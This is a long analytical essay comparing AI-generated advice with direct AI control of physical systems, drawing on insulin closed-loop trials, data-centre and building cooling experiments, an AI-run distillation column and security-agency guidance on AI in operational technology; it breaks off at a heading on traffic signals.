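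A glucose sensor typically lags the blood by several minutes, and a dose of fast-acting insulin has its peak effect an hour or more after it is given and keeps working for several hours. A controller that did not account for earlier doses would keep adding insulin when glucose was already about to fall, so pumps and dosing apps track how much insulin is still active. A controller also cannot remove insulin, so after an overdose it can only stop delivery, and the patient has to eat something.

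The standard measure is time in range, the percentage of time that the sensor shows glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day. Researchers also report HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months.

### What the automatic loop adds

Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to 26 weeks with either a closed-loop system called Control-IQ or a sensor and a pump that they managed themselves. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other, an adjusted difference of 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Time with low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) fell from 3.6% to 1.6% in the closed-loop group and from 2.8% to 2.3% in the other. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that the patient needs someone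 else's help). One closed-loop user developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the part that carries insulin into the body failed.

Other trials give similar results. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, cites a meta-analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants, in which automatic delivery raised time in range by 11.7 percentage points. In *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, Di Molfetta, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025) pooled the time that closed-loop users spent in and below range in 37 trials. Adults spent 70.8% of the time in range and 2.0% below it, while younger people spent 64.1% in range and 3.8% below it. Di Molfetta and colleagues also found signs of possible publication bias in the time-in-range results, so the pooled figures may be somewhat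 off.

The NHS's *Randomized Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* summarises a 16-week randomised trial with 101 children. Time in range rose from 53% to 67% in the children who used the loop and from 51% to 55% in those who didn't. The difference between the groups was about 11 percentage points, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the loop group alone would have given 14.

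A follow-up trial, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes of Use of CLC Versus PLGS in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Beck and Raghinaru, 2020), randomly assigned 109 people who had used Control-IQ for six months either to keep it or to switch to a simpler rule on the same pump and sensor. The simpler rule suspends insulin when it predicts low glucose but does nothing about high glucose, so switching removed most of the loop. Over 13 weeks, time in range among those who switched fell from 70.0% to 60.4%, slightly below the 61.8% they had before they first used the loop. Their time below 70 mg/dL went from 1.6% to 1.8%, compared with 3.9% before the loop.

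If the pre-loop figures represent the old practice, the simple rule kept none of the loop's gain in time in range but about 88% of its reduction in low glucose. This calculation compares the same people at different times, so it is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, which had a similar result. People who switched to the simple rule spent 5.9 percentage points less time in range than those who kept the loop, with no detectable difference in low glucose. A crude rule that guards against one danger can therefore provide most of the protection against it without improving overall control.

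None of these gains required an AI to watch the patient. Engineers designed the Control-IQ algorithm in advance and installed it in a pump, so it is a handed-over controller, and the trials measure the value of fast feedback. More elaborate software can also be handed over this way. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Pryor and colleagues replaced an existing control algorithm with a small neural network. The network takes up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500, and 99% of its commands differed from the original's by less than 0.032 units of insulin.

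A finished controller can still contain mistakes. In March 2019 researchers found an error in Control-IQ that could stop insulin for several hours or deliver an unwanted bolus when the pump restarted. They suspended automatic control for up to four weeks, and patients ran their pumps by hand until an update arrived. The error caused no serious adverse events. The suspension interrupted the follow-up trial for nearly everyone who had kept the loop. Time in range was 67.6% with the suspended weeks included and 69.1% without them, which implies a level in the low 60s while the loop was off. Patients could therefore take over safely, though they lost most of the benefit, but manual control would not be a safe fallback for a system that goes out of control in seconds.

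### Advice every day, week or three weeks

*Insulin dose optimization using an automated artificial intelligence-based decision support system* (Nimri and colleagues, 2020) compared dosing advice from software with advice from specialist physicians. For six months, 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps had their doses adjusted every three weeks, guided by either the software or a physician. Glucose was in the target range 50.2% of the time in the software group and 51.6% in the physician group, close enough to meet the trial's test that the software was not meaningfully worse. All three severe diabetes-related events occurred in the physician group. The result suggests that software can replace the specialist in this role, but the trial did not measure how much the advice helped, because both groups received it.

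*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison with daily advice, in 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body usually still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. Each day the software recommended doses for the next 24 hours, and physicians reviewed them on morning rounds. Over five days, time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with senior physicians, a difference that could be due to chance. Again, every patient had an expert or the equivalent adjusting the doses.

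A later trial, reported in *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), included a comparison group that received no weekly advice. The participants were 84 adults with type 1 diabetes who injected insulin and had an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. All of them used a glucose sensor and an app that calculated meal doses. For half, an algorithm also analysed the past week's data and recommended new app settings and a new basal dose. After 12 weeks, HbA1c had fallen from 8.6% to 8.1% with the weekly advice and from 8.6% to 8.5% without it. The adjusted difference was 0.40 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.75).

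Time in range didn't differ between the groups. Kobayati and colleagues suggest that glucose fluctuates too much between weekly adjustments, whereas a closed-loop pump adjusts every five to ten minutes. They also mention the small sample and the less accurate sensors.

Weekly advice comes about 2,000 times less often than adjustments made every five minutes, so it can't correct this evening's glucose. It can correct settings that are wrong for weeks at a time, such as the amount of insulin per gram of carbohydrate. The patient still chooses each dose, while the algorithm recommends slower changes to the settings. When a busy person has to choose and inject each dose, better settings can lower average glucose without removing most of the swings.

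Even that benefit is uncertain. Kobayati and colleagues cite three earlier randomised trials of advice for people who inject insulin, with 80, 37 and 54 participants, and none improved glucose control. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1* reports that one of them, by Bisio and colleagues, included real-time dosing advice as well as reviews of past data, so more frequent advice isn't enough by itself. Rodrigues and colleagues reviewed seven trials and concluded that results depend heavily on whether people accept and act on the recommendations.

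In the newer trials, people accepted nearly all the recommendations. Physicians in the hospital study adopted 752 of 760 daily recommendations, and patients in the weekly study overrode only 41 of 504. Large cumulative changes in the weekly study needed a clinician's approval, and clinicians approved all 50 unchanged. The recommendations may have been good, but these figures are no evidence that the reviewers would have caught a bad one.

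### Why the trials give no share of value kept

The gain from advice can't be reliably expressed as a share of the gain from the loop, because the result depends on the outcome measured. Weekly advice reduced HbA1c by 0.40 points and Control-IQ reduced it by 0.33, which would put the share at 121%. By time in range, the same two trials would put it near zero.

Neither figure means much, because the patients in the two trials were too different. Those in the advice trial injected insulin and started with an average HbA1c of 8.6%, while most of those in the Control-IQ trial already used pumps and the starting average was 7.4%. Patients who start with a higher HbA1c usually have more room to improve. The estimates are also too imprecise, since taking opposite ends of the two confidence intervals for HbA1c gives shares from about 10% to nearly 600%.

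The results for three-weekly advice are no easier to use. Participants ended with 50% of their time in range, compared with 55% for the children who managed without a loop and 67% for those who had one. The formula then gives a share of about −40%, which would mean that advice did harm. The numbers are more likely to reflect different ages, equipment and starting points. The loop's gain also depends on the patients. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 adults and found a gain of 22 points over conventional insulin delivery, about twice the usual figure for type 1.

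A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning similar patients to a sensor and pump alone, the same equipment with periodic advice, or the same equipment with automatic control. None of the trials reviewed here had all three groups. On present evidence, fast automatic feedback gives a large and repeatable gain in time in range, while slow advice sometimes lowers average glucose but often has no measurable effect.

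### The patient's part in the automatic loop

Most commercial closed-loop systems are hybrids. The patient tells the pump about a meal, usually by entering the carbohydrates, and the pump gives a bolus at once. Insulin acts slowly, so if the controller waited for the sensor to show a rise, the insulin would take effect too late to keep up with the glucose from the meal. The announcement works like the advance signal to the power station's boiler.

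The 11-point gain therefore comes from the software and the patient together. In the 2019 trial, the gain was larger at night, when few people eat. Patients using the loop were in range 76% of the time at night and 70% by day, compared with 59% for the comparison group in both periods. Some of the difference between night and day comes from the algorithm, which aims for a lower glucose level towards morning. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pools seven trials of the same system, reports similar gains by day and night, so the larger gain at night may not be general.

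Researchers are also testing full loops that need no announcements. In Pryor and colleagues' study, six adults with type 1 diabetes spent 67.7% of their time in range without announcing meals and 70.5% when they used a simplified meal bolus. Six people are too few to establish a difference that small. The participants in *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults* had type 2 diabetes and needed dialysis. Among the 26 with enough data, glucose was in a narrower target range, roughly 100 to 180 mg/dL, 52.8% of the time with a full loop and 37.7% with standard treatment.

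### From patients to industrial plants

The size of the benefit from automatic insulin dosing probably doesn't carry over to chemical plants. Without automatic control, a person has to make the frequent dosing adjustments around work and sleep. In a plant, conventional controllers already make the fast adjustments, so an AI would mostly choose their setpoints, which is more like changing insulin settings each week than running the closed-loop pump. It should be easier to benefit from good settings in a plant, though, because a valve controller applies them every second, while a person can miss doses.

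The method carries over better. A company rarely has 168 similar reactors to divide into groups, but it could randomly assign weeks on one plant to advice or direct control. This design can fail if one period affects the next. Kobayati and colleagues decided against having each patient try both treatments because reversing a large dose change that had helped would be unethical, and patients might keep using what they had learned. Plant operators would also remember a good setpoint. Randomising weeks would work best for actions whose effects fade quickly, such as adjusting a pump's speed.

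Rare, serious harms remain hard to measure. The 112 closed-loop users in the 2019 trial had no severe hypoglycaemia in about 56 patient-years, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about five cases per 100 patients a year.

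## Cooling data centres and buildings, first by advice and then by direct control

In 2016, Google's AI recommended cooling settings for the company's own plants, and human operators applied them. By 2018, a successor was adjusting the equipment directly every five minutes. Google's published figures can't be used to measure how much was lost by relying on advice instead of automatic control, but they do show what the operators disliked about working from advice.

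### Google's before-and-after comparison

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the earlier system. Engineers trained neural networks on temperatures, pump speeds, setpoints and other data that thousands of sensors had already collected. One group of networks predicted the site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by that of its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could rule out recommendations that would break operating limits. On a typical test day at a live data centre, PUE fell sharply when the engineers switched the recommendations on and jumped back up when they switched them off.

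The reported cut was up to 40% of cooling energy, or 15% of the site's overhead (the energy that doesn't reach the computers). Cooling must therefore have made up a little over a third of the overhead. If a site used 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15% cut would save 1.8 units, or 1.6% of the site's total energy.

Gamble and Gao report that the later system delivered an improvement of 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later. Comparing this 30% with the earlier 40% does not show that advice worked better.

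| | Advice (2016) | Direct control (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who applied the settings | Operators | The AI, through the site's control system |
| Measure | Energy used for cooling | Energy per unit of cooling delivered |
| Compared with | The AI switched off | Performance before AI control |
| Where | One live data centre | Several data centres |
| Reported improvement | Up to 40% | 12%, rising to about 30% |

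If the servers give off more heat, total cooling energy can rise even as the energy used per unit of cooling falls. The 2018 baseline is also hard to interpret, because the operators had already learned some better habits from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. If the baseline period included those habits, the 30% improvement was in addition to some of the gains from the advice. The engineers also restricted the 2018 system to a narrower operating range, giving up some savings for safety.

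Even the rise from 12% to 30% may be partly due to the weather. Gamble and Gao credit it to the training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. But nine months doesn't cover every season, and the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual.

The documented loss from working by advice was labour. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took "too much operator effort and supervision", and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. The request suggests they thought the advice was saving energy. Google didn't report how many hours the work took or how many recommendations the operators carried out, so the labour can't be included in an estimate of the share of value that advice kept. Some energy savings could also have been lost if busy operators skipped recommendations.

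Direct control removed the operator's approval of each action. The system has eight safeguards, of which these are the main ones:

- The AI estimates its confidence in every possible action and discards those it is unsure about.
- The operators wrote the limits that each action must meet before it reaches the site's own check.
- Monitoring software watches for violations and moves the plant to a neutral state if the AI breaks a limit.
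- Control passes back smoothly, so that the equipment gets no sudden change.
- Operators can leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then take over.

This resembles the division Drexler proposed, with people setting the permitted range and the AI making the fast choices inside it.

### A three-month trial in two buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the same algorithm under much better controlled conditions. DeepMind and Google ran the trial with Trane, a supplier of building management systems, at a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At both sites, the AI controlled a chiller plant, which cools the water that carries heat out of the building.

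Every five minutes the AI received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers to run. Each decision had four steps:

1. Software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed a list of fixed rules.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits.
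3. The software discarded any combination likely to break a limit, with a wider margin where the networks disagreed.
4. In 95% of decisions it took the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In the other 5% it tried a promising combination about which the networks disagreed.

A full day of AI control therefore included about 14 small experiments. The team retrained the networks every day on all the data it had selected so far.

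At each site, the AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads, leaving out the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's settings wouldn't affect the other's results. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping occupants as comfortable as before.

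These numbers are more trustworthy than Google's earlier ones because both controllers ran the same plant in the same season, but they may not be typical of a full year. The AI did best in cool weather and at low loads, when the plant has spare capacity and there are more ways to run it. One site's trial ran from July to November, so it included a lot of cool weather. On the other hand, engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, and an average plant might have more room to improve.

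Some of the savings came from changing the temperature of the water that carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers. Cooling this water further takes more power in the towers but less in the chillers. Trane's rules set a fixed temperature, whereas the AI varied it with conditions and usually chose a lower one.

Both controllers ran in a closed loop, so the trial measures how much a better loop improves on an ordinary one and can't show how much performance would be lost by splitting the work. Measuring that loss would have required a third set of days on which operators applied the AI's recommendations by hand.

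Direct control also took a lot of work to set up. The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to write out every limit in advance. Some of the limits they wrote conflicted, which left the AI with no permitted action, and control then returned to Trane's rules. Others were too tight, and the engineers found several of these when they noticed the rule-based controller taking actions forbidden to the AI. A fair comparison would count this setup work as well as the continuing effort of applying advice, which Google's operators disliked.

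### Why old records taught the model so little

Luo and colleagues had nearly a year of records from the rule-based controller, but these were of limited use to the AI. The controller always responded to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings hardly ever changed. A model could therefore predict energy use well from the weather and the cooling load without using the settings. Such a model is useless for control because it predicts the same energy use whatever settings the controller chooses.

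Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem. The engineers found it by changing one setting in the model's input and comparing the predicted effect with what experts expected. For example, running two chillers takes more energy than running one when the building needs about 200 tons of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW), but less when it needs 800 tons. Early versions of the model made predictions that didn't change with the number of chillers.

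Cutting the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 helped, because it left the model fewer ways to predict energy use without the settings. But the model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power, affected energy use. The team finally trained it only on data from the AI's own periods of control, although they had about ten times as much data from rule-based control. They suspected that the rules had tied the settings so closely to conditions that the model couldn't separate their effects. As in Feldbaum's dual control, someone had to vary the settings to find out how the plant responds.

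Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem in *From Data to Valves*, where they built a simulator from a hotel's operating records to train a controller for its cooling valves. The old control system opened valves when rooms were hot, so the records linked open valves with hot rooms. On some equipment, the simulator reproduced that link instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. In one check of the simulator, opening a valve went with lower energy use on 26 of 45 units, the reverse of the pattern in the real data. The team had to add physical rules to correct the simulator.

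Luo and colleagues collected new data slowly because each site had only one plant. One reading every five minutes produces fewer than 300 examples a day, and the managers expected the AI to match the old rules within a few weeks. Some settings provided even less data, such as the number of chillers running, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours. The engineers therefore used a simple form of layered control, with separate rules for the number of chillers and the AI making the faster choices.

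The team also had too little time to test the components separately. To find out whether leaving out the old records helped, for example, they would have needed to run two versions of the AI through enough different weather for a fair comparison. The 9% and 13% savings are therefore for the whole system, including the daily retraining, and nobody knows how much a model frozen on the first day would have saved.

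### How far AI cooling has spread

The Luo trial consisted of two three-month experiments, and much of the research hasn't got even that far. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, reviewed 28 studies of ways to control data centres and found that 18 used only simulation, while five reached physical hardware or a working facility. They classified the studies from abstracts, so the counts are approximate.

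Meta has one of the larger systems in service, and it used a physics simulator to avoid experimenting on live servers (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). Starting from real past conditions, the software tries different airflow settings in the simulator, and the best results become training data for the controller. The simulator can also produce weather and computing loads that the site hasn't yet had, which makes up for the lack of variety in old records if the simulator is accurate.

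Since a pilot began in 2021, Meta's controller has directly set the airflow in one data-centre region, a job previously done by a simple formula with a few inputs. Over a couple of years it cut the supply fans' energy use by an average of 20% and water use by 4%. Fans are only part of a cooling system, so the percentage saving on all cooling energy would be smaller. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. ("Closed-loop" in that title refers to a sealed water circuit, not feedback.) Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, and neither account gives a saving for those.

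Other companies are at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports that the two firms planned to start a joint trial in July 2026. Their system will predict the servers' temperatures and adjust the cooling to match.

The strongest case for designing a controller entirely from old records comes from a commercial data centre in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller on 15 to 20 months of logs from two server rooms, without a simulator or experiments. The controller then adjusted the fans and water valves of the rooms' air-cooling units every five minutes. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, it cut the units' energy use relative to the servers' by 14% to 21% while keeping the cold-aisle temperature within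 its limit.

Like the logs Luo and colleagues used, these covered only a narrow range of fan speeds and valve openings, because the old controllers had kept within it. Zhan and colleagues compensated by giving the model information in advance, such as which units affect which parts of the room. They also required its predictions to obey a physical symmetry and penalised the controller for straying far from past actions. These additions may explain why existing logs were enough here, although the task was also different and the logs were longer. On a small test system, two other learning methods sometimes used less energy but let the air get too warm.

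The data centre's operator let the AI run four cooling units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. Savings tended to grow as the AI controlled more units. The highest figures, 20% and 21%, come from autumn runs of one or two days. Judging from the arithmetic, their baseline appears to be seven and a half hours of ordinary control in May, so I would put more weight on the 14-day comparison described below.

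Measuring only part of a building can inflate savings. If an AI lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the rooms next door, which then need more heating. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) simulates a building in which an AI controls one of two zones during a cold spell. Heating that zone costs $1.83 less over five days, an apparent saving of 18%. Heating the other zone costs $1.21 more, so the whole building saves only $0.62. Of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, only 34 covered tests that controlled a whole building, and none of the other 46 allowed for this heat flow.

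Zhan and colleagues' main results largely avoid the problem, because they appear to include the electricity used by every air-cooling unit in the room, even those the AI didn't control. They exclude the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. But the pumps' speed and the water temperature barely changed in two short before-and-after checks, which suggests that the AI wasn't simply shifting electricity use to that equipment.

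### Whether a frozen controller keeps its savings

A frozen controller still responds to its sensors but can't revise its rule when the plant changes. Luo and colleagues describe several such changes. Scale, dirt, biofilm and corrosion reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Temperature readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensors. During the trial, engineers also made several changes to the software that passes the AI's commands to the equipment.

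Sensor drift shows how a useful adaptation can become a mistake. At one point the sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the water had to stay at or below 45°F. The AI learned to request 47°F from a chiller to get 45°F in the pipe, which saved energy. If a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, a controller without further training would keep requesting 47°F and the water would exceed the limit. Daily retraining might not fix this immediately either, because most of the training data would still come from before the correction. An independent check on the pipe temperature would catch the violation much sooner.

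Simulations give some reason to expect that a controller can cope with ordinary variation after it stops learning. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes work by Brandi and colleagues, who tried a trained heating controller under different weather, occupancy and temperature requirements. It saved 5% to 12% of heating energy, both when its rule was fixed and when it kept learning. However, these variations don't test whether a fixed controller can cope as the equipment ages.

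*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) comes closer by testing a trained controller on simulated buildings with worse insulation. The controller kept the rooms comfortable but used more energy in every case. A badly insulated house needs more heat under any controller, so the test doesn't show how much of the increase retraining would have prevented.

Field trials so far have been too short, or reported in too little detail, to settle the question. In Zhan and colleagues' longest comparison, the AI ran four of the ten units in one room for two weeks, followed by two weeks of ordinary control. The AI was more efficient at every server load, but two weeks is too short for much fouling or sensor drift. The same review of building control describes a controller that Silvestri and colleagues ran in a real building for a two-month cooling season. It controlled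 temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Meta's pilot lasted much longer, but the company published an average saving rather than a trend, so a gradual decline wouldn't show. Ullah and colleagues cite field evidence that learned controllers do get worse as conditions change, but don't say how much worse.

Ali and colleagues' hotel project provides some recent evidence on ageing models. They abandoned their first controller partly because it was frozen and couldn't adapt. Its replacement learns every night from the hotel's records. Both versions have run only in shadow mode, in which the software logs its choices but doesn't carry them out, so neither has saved any energy yet.

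A separate model in the same project estimates how much energy a hotel would have used under ordinary control. It matched total use over one 46-day period to within 0.07%, but over another period it was wrong by about 6%. Retraining it on a longer history cut that error to 1.4%. An outdated model could hide most of a 9% saving or show a saving where there was none, so the model needs updating as well as the controller.

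Even a well-run test would take a long time to detect a slow decline. Ali and colleagues calculate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks, and a 5% saving about four months. The time needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so by the same formula, measuring a two-percentage-point loss of savings would take roughly two years, and the plant would keep changing during that time.

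Owners can update a controller without letting it change unsupervised, because each new version can be a deliverable that people or software test before it takes over. Luo and colleagues decided whether to put a new model into service mainly by using their tests of expected effects. Ali and colleagues score each night's candidate on days left out of its training, and keep the old file so they can go back to it. For slow fouling, a new version every few weeks might be enough. A recalibrated sensor calls for a new version straight away, which staff could trigger from the maintenance log.

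The new versions would still need informative data. If the installed controller always follows its rule, its records may be as little use for designing the next version as the records from Trane's rule-based controller were. The AI could build a few deliberate variations into each controller it hands over, as Luo and colleagues did with 5% of their decisions, and keep them within limits the operators have approved.

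## How plants, traffic signals and cloud services divide the work today

Oil refineries and chemical plants split their control work into layers decades ago. In the bottom layer, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers move the valves, basing each correction on the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. Many plants add advanced process control, which uses a model of the process to adjust the PID controllers' setpoints. Above that, some plants run an optimiser that looks for the most profitable targets for the whole site, given current prices and raw material quality.

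### Plant-wide optimisers

A typical optimiser runs every few hours. It waits until the plant is steady, fits its model to the latest measurements and calculates new targets. In closed-loop mode, software passes the targets straight to the layer below. In advisory mode, operators enter the targets they accept. Some engineers call advisory mode "open loop", but it is repeated advice, because fresh measurements still shape the next set of targets.

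Entering the targets by hand causes little delay. If the optimiser runs every four hours and an operator takes ten minutes to enter the results, the targets take effect about 4% of a cycle late. A bigger risk is that operators don't enter them at all. Companies seldom publish a comparison of manual and automatic entry on the same plant. They usually report the gain over the plant's previous operation, which combines the benefit of better targets with any benefit of entering them automatically.

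The one-number model gives a rough estimate of how much poor uptake might worsen control. In its two-layer version, where the ideal setpoint wanders slowly, a new setpoint every ten steps gave an average squared distance from the ideal of 1.055. If the operator ignores half of the recommendations at random, the setpoint is on average 15.5 steps out of date instead of 5.5, and the average squared distance rises about 9%, to 1.155. Real operators don't skip recommendations at random. A busy operator may miss several in a row during an upset, when the ideal setpoints move most, and a careful one may reject mainly the bad ones.

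### An AI that moves the valves

In early 2022 an AI system took over part of the bottom layer at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose rubber business later became ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, reports that the AI ran part of a distillation column for 35 days without a break. A distillation column heats a mixture to separate its ingredients by boiling point. This one extracts butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature.

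The plant's conventional automation had been unable to control two valves. The valves had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. A shower of rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature, so operators set the valves by hand, day and night.

The project took 18 months and moved control to the AI in stages:

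1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm learned a control rule on it.
2. They ran the rule on past operating data to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They ran it on live data, and experienced operators judged its instructions. Yokogawa's *“A world's first” is now routine*, a later account of the project, adds that operators entered the AI's valve settings into the control system themselves at this stage.
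4. The AI then set the valves directly. The plant's existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in place.

Plant staff could stop the AI at any time and return to normal operation. During the 35 days, several operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. They later grew comfortable with the AI, and the products met their specifications throughout. But the calls suggest that being able to stop the AI is less useful when operators can't tell an unfamiliar action from a wrong one.

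The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system. According to Yokogawa (2023), the system cut steam use and the resulting carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. The 40% applies to the steam previously used to hold the liquid level, so the saving for the whole plant would be smaller.

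These figures come from the companies and compare the AI with manual control. The two didn't run on alternate days, unlike the controllers in Luo and colleagues' trial of building cooling, so changes in weather or raw material could explain some of the difference. The companies also didn't publish steam use for the stage when operators typed in the AI's settings. That figure would have allowed a rare comparison between advice and direct control, with the same AI on the same equipment. Typing in the settings seems likely to lose some of the benefit, since the plant's staff say a person can't work both valves at once.

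What Yokogawa calls "autonomous control AI" has much in common with a handed-over controller. The companies' accounts give no sign that the rule changed itself while running the column.

The evidence is less clear on how long such a rule stays useful. In 2023 Yokogawa said one benefit was that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Its later account describes a new, more stable version that started running in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both can be true if the old model would have coped but the engineers chose to improve it, or if there was a second shutdown. Either way, the year of good results doesn't show how the model that ran the first 35 days would perform over a year. The staff were also building another version to hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%, and planned to return to the existing version if the new one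 failed.

Yokogawa also offers arrangements in which the AI has less direct control. In one, the AI enters setpoints for a conventional controller, and in another it only suggests setpoints to operators. Yokogawa says the advantage of suggestions is that results no longer vary with the operator's skill, but this assumes that operators follow them.

### Setpoints are safer to delegate than control rules

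Large language models are too slow and unpredictable to move valves every second, so engineers usually place them higher up. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of such designs, describe a model that chooses a set of parameters, θ, every few seconds or minutes. A fast conventional controller applies

u = κ(x; θ),

where x is the state of the plant, u is the action and κ is the control rule. It keeps using the same θ until the next one arrives.

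This lets engineers reuse the theory of late and missing readings. A slow reply from the language model is a delay, and a failed call is a missed update that leaves the old θ in place. A hallucination (a plausible but false output) acts as a disturbance. If changing θ by one unit never changes the action by more than L, an error of size δ in θ changes the action by at most L·δ. A plant that tolerates disturbances of that size will therefore tolerate language model errors of up to δ.

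Whether such an L exists depends on what θ is. In the one-number model, suppose θ is a setpoint r and the fast controller applies u = r − a·x. Then x_next = r + w. If the language model sets r two degrees too high, the room stays two degrees too warm on average until the next update, but the error doesn't grow.

Now suppose θ is the strength of the correction, so that u = −θ·x and

x_next = (a − θ)·x + w.

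With a = 1.1, the plant is stable only if θ lies between 0.1 and 2.1. If the language model returns θ = 0.05, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.05, and a deviation of 1 grows to about 130 after 100 steps. An error of δ in θ now changes the action by δ·|x|, which grows with the deviation, so no single L holds for every deviation.

Du and Chan include both setpoints and correction strengths among the parameters a language model might choose. They call their stability argument a design template, not a theorem, and name the shortage of formal proofs as the field's central open problem. Until more proofs exist, a plant owner has more justification for letting an AI choose setpoints within a tested range than for letting it rewrite the rule that keeps the plant stable.

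### What security agencies advise

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from the US and six other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which gives voluntary advice to owners of critical infrastructure. It covers the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those in power stations, dams and water treatment works.

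The agencies suggest that operators put an AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, in which staff review and record each modification, but they urge caution when AI influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI is actively updating the control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person has to intervene, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

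Formal review suits slow decisions. In one hypothetical case in the document, an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, which leaves plenty of time to review each prediction. Hourly setpoints would require 24 reviews a day, so a plant that wanted them would probably have to approve a range once and let operators or software work within it, as Google did with its cooling system.

The agencies also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. A person may catch an unsafe action, but requiring approval makes the loop slower. For a fast process, owners therefore have to limit the AI by moving it to a slower layer and leaving the rest to ordinary automation. The advice still leaves room for fast AI, and its examples include small pre-trained models that run inside local controllers and help keep equipment in a known safe state.

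CISA and its partners are stricter about language models, which they write "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models can fabricate information. They place language models mostly in business systems, working on data exported from the plant. Xia (2026) is much more hopeful about language model agents in the thesis *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, but concludes that people still need to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

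Some of the advice favours deliverables for security reasons unrelated to the AI's goals. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no lasting connection back in, since attackers could use such a connection. An AI outside the network can't operate a valve directly, so its recommendations have to enter through a controlled route. The drawback is that the AI can't respond quickly to unexpected events.

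Owners should also decide in advance when to abandon the AI and return to conventional automation or manual control. But the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. The Yokkaichi operators had controlled their two valves by hand for years before the AI took over. Their successors may never have done so, which would make manual control a much less useful fallback than it was during the trial.

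### Traffic signals

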